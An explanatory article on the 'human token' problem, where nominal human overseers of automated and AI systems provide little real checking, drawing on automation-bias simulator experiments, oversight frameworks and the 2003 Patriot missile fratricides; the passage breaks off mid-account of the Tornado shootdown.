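# The "human token" problem: when a human in the loop provides no real oversight

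## What a human in the loop is for, and when the role is only nominal

Human oversight means assigning a person to check what an automated system proposes or does, with the authority to stop the system or change the result. Hospitals, armies, insurers and public offices rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. In its most familiar form, the human in the loop, a machine's proposal takes effect only after a person approves it.

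*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from radiology. Software analyses CT scans of the head, highlights regions that may show bleeding and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reviews the flags, interprets the images and makes the diagnosis. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

Suppose two radiologists do this job with the same software. One reads every scan and compares that reading with the software's. The other is forty scans behind, glances at the score and signs. Both have the same formal authority, and both sign each diagnosis. But when the software misses a bleed, only the radiologist who reads the scans has much chance of finding it. The hurried one is a human token, a person who has a formal role in a decision process but hardly changes which errors get through.

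"Human token" is not a standard term and has no settled origin, but several other terms have similar meanings. "Rubber stamp" is the everyday term for approval without scrutiny. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that looks supervised although the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adapts its title from "greenwashing" to describe publicity in which a vendor or commentator mentions a human to make a system look good and leaves out uncomfortable facts. "Human token" is broader than fictional oversight because it can apply even when the reviewer, like the hurried radiologist, may be perfectly capable and nobody has lied about the role. Whether the term applies depends on the reviewer's effect on errors, which can in principle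 be measured.

An overseer is the person assigned to check the machine, whatever their job title. When the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene, the usual term is "human on the loop". The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines the term more narrowly, for systems that run too fast or in too great a volume for people to follow. Under that definition, nobody expects the person to step in before an error occurs, and at best they can switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards.

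Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the term "human in the loop". In early work on remote-controlled machines, the loop was a circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller, who could be a person, and the controller sent instructions back to the motors. A decision about a diagnosis or a loan has no such return path. In ordinary speech, someone whom colleagues "keep in the loop" only hears about things. Because the phrase can mean either controlling or being informed, an organisation can use it to suggest that people have control when they are only being informed. The criticism is fair, but the term is now too common to avoid.

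### Four purposes

Organisations put people into these arrangements for different reasons, and they rarely say which.

The most obvious purpose of a human in the loop is to catch errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main objective of oversight and base their account of when it works on that objective. They also note the awkward fact that many organisations buy an automated system because human experts make mistakes, and then appoint those same experts to check it.

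A person may also be there to make moral or legal judgements. Sterz and colleagues report the hope that people are better than machines at weighing ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual individual cases. This purpose would remain even if the software made no technical errors, because a correct prediction that a tenant will fall behind on the rent does not settle whether to evict them.

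A human in the loop also gives an organisation someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, because that person signed off on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) draws on Elish's point that such a person can end up protecting the machine, since a faulty system stays in service once a human has taken the blame.

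Finally, a human reassures the public. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave this as one reason people would always remain in automated plants: "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". But in 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argued that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm.

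A human token catches few errors and exercises little judgement, but can still sign the form and reassure the public, at least until something goes wrong. An organisation that mainly wanted the signature or the reassurance therefore has no particular reason to notice that the checking has stopped.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to the human and which to the machine. Its literature begins with air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, planned a programme of research for the American authorities, and in the course of it compared people with the machines of the day. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce all eleven statements of the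 comparison, which in slightly shortened form are these:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
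| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Reading their list literally, as a recipe for automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator, ignores that warning. The warning was sound, since software that finds bleeding in a CT scan perceives patterns, a task the list assigns to humans.

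Watching the machine fits badly in either column. Doubts about human monitors are as old as the field. In the foreword to the 1951 report, the psychologist Morris Viteles expected readers to dispute both the view that men are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and the proposal to give machines the main responsibility for monitoring.

Fitts's list treats each task as belonging to one side or the other. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced that choice with a scale of ten levels:

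1. The human does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
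9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts with no human part at all.

Approval tasks are at level 5, where an overseer who does nothing blocks the action. At level 6, just one step up, the same inaction lets it go ahead.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the radiology example, the software does much of the analysis, while people choose the diagnosis and carry out the treatment. The split matters for oversight because a person can have full authority to choose an action and still depend on the machine for all their information. A radiologist who sees only the probability score, for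 example, is free to disagree with it but has no grounds for doing so.

Both schemes describe formal authority. The careful radiologist and the hurried one sit at the same level and the same stage.

A deeper objection is to the idea of handing over tasks one at a time. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In 2002, the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized what they called the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave the rest of the job as it was. For example, software changes a radiologist's task from searching an image to judging a claim about it, and the new task has its own typical mistakes. Dekker and Woods recommended that developers stop asking "who does what" and work out how to make automated systems good "team players".

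Much of the later literature on human–machine teaming takes up that recommendation. It treats the human and the machine as interdependent, so the designer has to specify what each requires from the other. The National Academies' glossary of the field includes "common ground", the shared knowledge and assumptions that joint work requires, and "directability", the capacity to influence a partner's behaviour and be influenced in turn. Task allocation can also change during the work, with the machine taking on more when the human is busy and handing tasks back later.

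de Winter and Dodou are not persuaded that this makes the old list obsolete. In their view the newer and more detailed models tend to apply to narrow settings, and many have faced tests only in laboratories, whereas Fitts's list still captures the main regularity, that people automate what machines do better. They defend it as a theory that explains past decisions, which is a more modest role than a guide to new ones. Nor have the teaming researchers disposed of the question of who does what. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, still count role allocation among the key challenges.

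Teamwork is also in some tension with checking. A check is valuable partly because it is independent, and an overseer who starts from the machine's assessment of the case may repeat the machine's mistake. Sterz and colleagues call this anchoring. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant, for example, pays more attention to whatever fits the score. One remedy they discuss is to withhold the machine's output until the person has formed a view, though the person and the machine then work together less closely than a team designer would want.

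### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument is five pages long, and most later work on human oversight draws on it.

Designers of automated systems may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. They still have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

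Taking over from an automated process requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring the process may no longer be skilled at running it. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. A monitor who must suddenly take over has no time for this and acts on minimal information. Since something is probably wrong with the process at that moment, the job requires more skill than usual.

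Bainbridge concluded from the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

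The most serious irony is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when the two disagree.

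Some of the proposed remedies add expense or reduce efficiency. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault also hides it. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

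In 2017, Mica Endsley described this pattern as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what is going on or be able to take over.

These arguments apply only partly to approval tasks. Unlike an operator watching a dial that rarely moves, a radiologist has a steady flow of cases that each require action. But in both jobs the event that matters is rare. Someone who reviews ninety-eight sound proposals for every two bad ones is busy all day and still sees an error only occasionally. The skill problem also applies wherever software does the first reading and people get less practice at it. The argument about competence is weaker here, because a person who is worse than the machine on average can still catch some of its mistakes if the two err on different cases.

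### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who work in computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone who has only what the group calls "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections in a workplace that routinely ignores them. An option that is real but unattractive, like halting a whole production line, still counts.

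*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Even an expert often cannot meet this condition with only a few seconds per case.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Drunkenness and severe lack of sleep undermine it, and so can a badly designed job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander.

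An overseer has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk. Conflicting duties can undermine this intention. In the group's example, a hiring manager must correct unfairness in the software's ranking and also invite only the best candidates, but the only available correction is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Accountability, such as a duty to explain decisions, may make an overseer more attentive. But if every override requires a report, an overseer who cannot think of a good explanation may let the machine's answer stand.

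Psychologists have named several ways in which a willing overseer can fail to provide real oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, and flight simulator experiments did much to establish it. It produces omission errors, when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks an unflagged bleed. It also produces commission errors, when a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a radiologist treats a flagged shadow as a bleed against the clinical signs. Complacency is checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants, usually after a long run without errors. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval. None of these requires laziness. As Sterz and colleagues observe, it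 is rational to turn to other work when a system performs reliably, which is also when people get into the habit of checking it less.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They summarize their theory in a formula in which effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer in a moral crumple zone who lacked power, knowledge or self-control was therefore not morally responsible for the failure, even if they signed the form. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility follows different rules.

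Oversight can be more or less effective, the power and knowledge an overseer needs vary with the setting, and the account deliberately leaves open how much is enough. That limits its use as a test, but it works well for diagnosing a failed check, because one can ask which condition was missing. Designers have also found it useful. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) combines the conditions with research on what makes work motivating, on the reasoning that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely, even if no interface can stop an overseer who means harm.

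Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, define success by results. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
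- Synergy: a person intervenes on the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where human and machine together outperform either alone.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and co-workers of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse in decision tasks but better in content-creation tasks. Adding a human lowered performance when the AI alone was better than the human, but the combination improved performance when the human alone was better. As models improve, a human who once improved the decisions may therefore begin to make them worse without doing anything differently.

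Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring for errors as a signal detection task, in which the overseer must pick out a few meaningful cues from background noise. The cue must be available to the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be able and permitted to act, and the action must be feasible with the time and resources that the setting allows.

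The framework also spreads oversight over several people. In the hospital, the radiologist corrects single outputs, a clinical safety officer watches for patterns of false alarms and misses across many patients, and a governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients. A weak check on individual cases is less dangerous if someone else is monitoring the overall results. But adding people can also reduce checking. When the group applied its template to a hiring system with two official overseers, it found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

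### How far the human's input can change the result

Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a procedure can compute. They model a system with a human in the loop as an oracle machine, a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source (here, the human) and continues with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The human may also halt the program at any question, but halting does not count as a different output.

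Counting the real queries gives three types of arrangement, which the group illustrates with a route planner:

- *Trivial monitoring* has no real queries. The driver enters a destination, the planner produces one route, and the driver takes it or leaves it.
- *Endpoint action* has exactly one, and the human's answer is the output. The planner offers the fastest route, the most economical and so on, and the driver picks.
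- *Involved interaction* has more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says they want to visit a sibling, the planner asks when and with whom, and it may end up suggesting the train or a different day.

By this standard, much of what organisations call a human in the loop is trivial monitoring. An official who can only approve or reject a finished proposal has less control than a radiologist who can rewrite the software's finding. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that trivial monitoring has value, since the power to stop a machine can be crucial. But they consider it especially vulnerable to fatigue, automation bias and lack of courage.

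The classification is based on what the human's answer could do, so it cannot by itself reveal a human token. A designer can add questions that the machine could answer for itself, such as "What is 1+1?", the example Chiodo and colleagues give, or ask for a real judgement and then write the program to ignore it. The formal definition does not count a question as a real query if its answer is ignored, but the overseer may see no difference, and Chiodo and colleagues admit that verifying the type of a working system is difficult. The mathematics also leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to a single choice among 2^20 options, a little over a million, but no person could manage that choice.

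Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because they think it has the greatest potential for safety, giving a person more chances to spot a problem and bring in their own values. They concede that it makes responsibility harder to assign afterwards, and that many small exchanges can hide how superficially the person is engaged. Their case rests on what a human could contribute. Vaccaro's findings are a reason for caution, because in decision tasks more human influence has often meant worse results.

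### Override rate and detection rate

Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of all the machine's proposals that the overseer rejects or changes, to show that their overseers are doing something. The rate is easy to collect, but it is weak evidence, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 proposals, of which 200 are wrong, and two overseers each override 200 proposals, an override rate of 2%. The first examines every case and overrides exactly the 200 wrong proposals. The second picks 200 at random. Because 2% of all proposals are wrong, only about 4 of the random picks will be wrong, and the other 196 or so will be false overrides, meaning rejections of correct proposals. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that an overseer catches, is 100% for the first overseer and about 2% for the second. A third overseer who approves everything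 has an override rate and a detection rate of 0%.

| | Careful | Random | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Wrong proposals caught | 200 | about 4 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 100% | about 2% | 0% |
| False overrides | 0 | about 196 | 0 |
| Wrong proposals that take effect | 0 | about 196 | 200 |

The random overseer is a human token despite rejecting many proposals. They stop almost as few errors as the colleague who approves everything, and they do more damage because they also reject 196 sound proposals.

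The table uses the formula override rate = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of good proposals that the overseer wrongly rejects. Many combinations of *d* and *f* give the same override rate, and an overseer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%. The gap between *d* and *f* is a better sign of real checking than either the override rate or the detection rate alone, because *d* and *f* are equal for anyone who overrides at random.

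A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If a system errs 2% of the time, a perfect overseer approves 98% of its outputs. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise note that reviewers may pass most outputs unchanged either because the model is good or because the review is ceremonial.

To tell the careful overseer from the random one, someone has to find out which proposals were wrong. The random overseer approved 9,800 proposals, 196 of them wrong, so an audit of 500 approved cases would find about ten errors, compared with none for the careful overseer. But if the machine erred only once in 10,000 proposals, the same audit would most likely find nothing for either overseer. Rare errors require a larger audit or a seeded test, in which the organisation plants known errors in the normal flow of work and counts how many the overseer catches.

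## Flight simulator experiments on following a faulty aid

In the 1990s, a group of psychologists studying automation bias planted errors in flight simulators to see how many of a computer's mistakes people would catch when the correct information was displayed beside it.

### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

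Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at the other six. These are the averages per student:

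| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled well | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Omission errors at the six events the aid missed | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Commission errors at the six wrong instructions | 3.9 (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The two omission rates cover the same six events on the same gauges, so a general tendency to miss things cannot explain the gap. The scoring was also lenient, since pressing even the wrong button counted as noticing the event. Only one student with the aid never followed a wrong instruction, and almost a quarter followed all six. On average, these students resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions, which is a poor detection rate but well above a human token's.

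The aid still helped overall in this experiment. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and about six fewer on the other 12. If the students had responded at the same rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students made fewer errors if they thought the aid often gave wrong instructions, but the cause could run either way, because anyone who checks the gauges will discover more of the aid's failures.

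### Airline pilots and a false fire alert

Undergraduates working for course credit may not have cared much. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the aircraft's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

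Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some of them also "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and cited these to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. She suggests that experience can work against a pilot here, because experienced people tend to see what they expect to see. Audits of human oversight that rely on asking the overseers face a similar problem, since a person may sincerely report a check that never took place.

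The fire scenario tested only one false alarm and had no comparison group without the alert. Pilots also have good reason to act quickly when alerted to a fire. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with an automatic sensing system shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

### A shortcut or a failure of attention

Psychologists have explained these errors in two ways. One explanation is that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut because it is usually right and checking takes effort. Skitka also suggested social reasons. People may try less hard when they share a task with a computer, as they do in groups, or they may defer to it as an authority.

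The other explanation, from research on complacency, is that an operator with several things to do moves attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The operator then doesn't take in the gauge that contradicts the machine, so it has no influence on the decision.

The accounts are hard to tell apart for omission errors, since either way the person did not look. Commission errors offer a better test, because inattention cannot be the reason if someone reads the gauge, understands it and still follows the aid.

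Skitka tried to separate the possibilities by giving 200 students written scenarios. Some imagined being a pilot whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Others imagined driving a car or supervising a nuclear plant. For each choice, they learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were, for example 80% and 90%. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was close to zero in all three scenarios, and the students generally preferred the more reliable source. So when people had both pieces of information in front of them, they did not favour the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than reading and discounting them.

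Students in the scenarios also showed a preference for action. When one source called for stopping the car or shutting down the reactor and the other implied that nothing was wrong, they leaned towards the first, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the car, this happened only when stopping was safe. The aid in the simulator generally recommended doing something while the gauges implied doing nothing or something else, so this preference may explain some of the commission errors there. It may also have contributed to the engine shutdowns.

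But choosing on paper, when told how reliable each source is, is very different from flying. Later experiments recorded what people looked at before they accepted a machine's advice. In 2012, Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch reported on a simulated control task in which an aid diagnosed faults and participants could call up readings to verify the diagnosis. They found that people made commission errors for three reasons. Some checked too little, some saw the contradictory readings but discounted them, and some called up the right readings but did not take them in, which the researchers called "looking-but-not-seeing".

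A 2007 eye-tracking study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had similar results. Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator often failed to check which mode the autopilot was in, and sometimes they looked at the display without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Eye tracking can therefore prove only that someone didn't look, since a person can look without checking. It also can't easily distinguish a person who discounts a reading from one who never absorbs it. Asking people what they noticed doesn't help much either, given how the pilots in the fire scenario remembered it.

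Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the two accounts, arguing that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same attention process. In their model, how much attention a person withdraws depends on the person, the situation and the machine. Withdrawing attention usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right, so the habit strengthens until an error gets through. The model defines attention as both where people look and how they process what they see, so it also covers people who look at a reading without taking it in.

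This explains omission errors well but commission errors less completely, because some participants in 2012 discounted evidence they had seen. The difference matters when designing the check. An overseer who never looks needs time, fewer competing tasks or a more prominent display, while one who looks but defers to the machine needs to know when it is likely to be wrong.

### A second person, warnings and accountability

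The obvious remedies are to add another person, tell people to check, or warn them about the bias. Skitka tested all three in one experiment with 144 students. Half of the crews were pairs and half were one person. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some crews were told only that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, some that they *must*, and some also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

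None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The second crew member, the order to verify and the prompt on the screen made no significant difference to commission errors either. Only the explanation of the errors helped:

| Training | Commission errors out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

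*Automation bias and errors* (2000), a journal article on two-person crews, reports the same result for training and also finds that pairs missed unannounced events as often as people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true in the sense that they cannot eliminate it, but commission errors fell by about a third here, which is a worthwhile gain from a short briefing.

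The failure of the second person is more surprising, because if one person misses 31% of events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. But two people in a crew are not independent, since both see the same aid and each can rely on the other. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

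The set-up also gave the co-pilot little chance to help, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had many multiplication problems to do as well. The experiment is a fair test of a colleague who is nearby and busy, but it does not show that a second reviewer who examines each case separately would be useless.

Experiencing an aid's failures in training may work better than a warning. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey gave 24 participants a diagnostic aid in a process-control simulation and let some of them see it fail during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

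The evidence on accountability is mixed. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, and commission errors to both overlooking information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior. This explanation is more complicated than the one Skitka drew from the written scenarios, but it fits the later findings better.

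With professional pilots, however, Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect of the accountability they assigned. Mosier recounts that pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Airline pilots also answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter's instruction probably adds little. The results for pilots are less encouraging for organisations that rely on a signature to make a reviewer careful, and more relevant to them.

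### More automation and recovery from failure

These experiments mostly compared having an aid with not having one, or varied the people who used it. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis of what happens as the machine takes over more of the job. They ranked systems by degree of automation, using the four stages from acquiring information to carrying out an action. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work within a stage or covers a later stage.

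More automation improved performance while the machine worked. It also tended to lower workload, though less consistently. When the machine failed, people with more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. Bainbridge had predicted this trade-off from the way skill and knowledge decay.

The damage was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. A display that marks an unusual reading leaves the person to work out what to do, but one that recommends shutting down engine 1 has already done that for them. If the recommendation is wrong, the person has to reconstruct the situation before they can recover. Many approval tasks carry this risk because the overseer receives a finished recommendation.

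The trade-off may not be universal. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for it in 2020 among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Real operators work in teams, with long training and written procedures, while most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used much simpler tasks. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to test how people recover from failure before automating a decision, though it is a poor basis for estimating how badly operators in a particular control room would perform.

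### How far the results apply to modern AI

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the concept of automation bias to AI and links it to harms "that range from false legal accusations to death". In a more systematic 2025 review of 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, Romeo and Conti found that over-reliance persists with AI systems. It depends not only on trust and attention but also on users' expertise, their knowledge of AI and the effort required to verify an answer. Explanations of the AI's output, which designers often add to help people catch mistakes, can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple.

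The largest difference between the simulator and an office is probably how much effort checking takes. A student could catch any of the aid's errors by glancing at a gauge that was always right. An official who reviews an AI's assessment of a case may have to read the whole file, and the file may not settle the question. People who skip a check that takes a second have more reason to skip one that takes an hour. The simulator aid also gave instructions without reasons, whereas a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, which may distract the reviewer from the evidence against it.

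Another difference suggests the opposite. The students had to steer continuously while they monitored the gauges, and according to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Reviewers face that competition when they have forty cases waiting, but not when they have a single case and enough time.

The error rates of 41% and 65% do not transfer to other settings because they depend on one set of tasks and one aid, which failed at 12 events in 100. The comparison behind the omission rate is easier to reuse. Researchers can give some reviewers the machine's output, withhold it from others, and count how many of the same errors each group misses.

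## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Patriot crews had little information beyond what the system reported, whereas the participants in the simulator experiments could check a faulty aid against gauges that were always right.

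### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for a small crew, and answers to a battalion headquarters. The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on the system from the late 1970s and later studied the 2003 incidents for the Army. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes Patriot's two operating modes.

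In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An operator can also abort the missile in flight. But in both modes the radar and software first detect and classify an object, so the operator decides whether to shoot at something the machine has already labelled.

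Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its firing logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army's first guidance therefore told units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to direct each step. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

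*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the operator's job as supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process while a person sets its goals, watches and intervenes if necessary. The person learns about the process through the same computer, so an operator with a veto may have no basis for overruling the computer, like a radiologist who sees only the software's score.

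American policy required "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term, and that officials considered the requirement met by "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station".

### How the crew came to fire on the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings on the loss of the second aircraft.

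As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles picked up the Tornado on its radar. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so would be aimed at the battery itself. The descending Tornado met the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

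One criterion was the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically answers. The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but it did not have the codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado did not answer. Its ground crew had tested Mode 4 before take-off and its navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The failure might also have disabled Mode 1, so it is unclear how much the missing codes mattered.

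The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them on their screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

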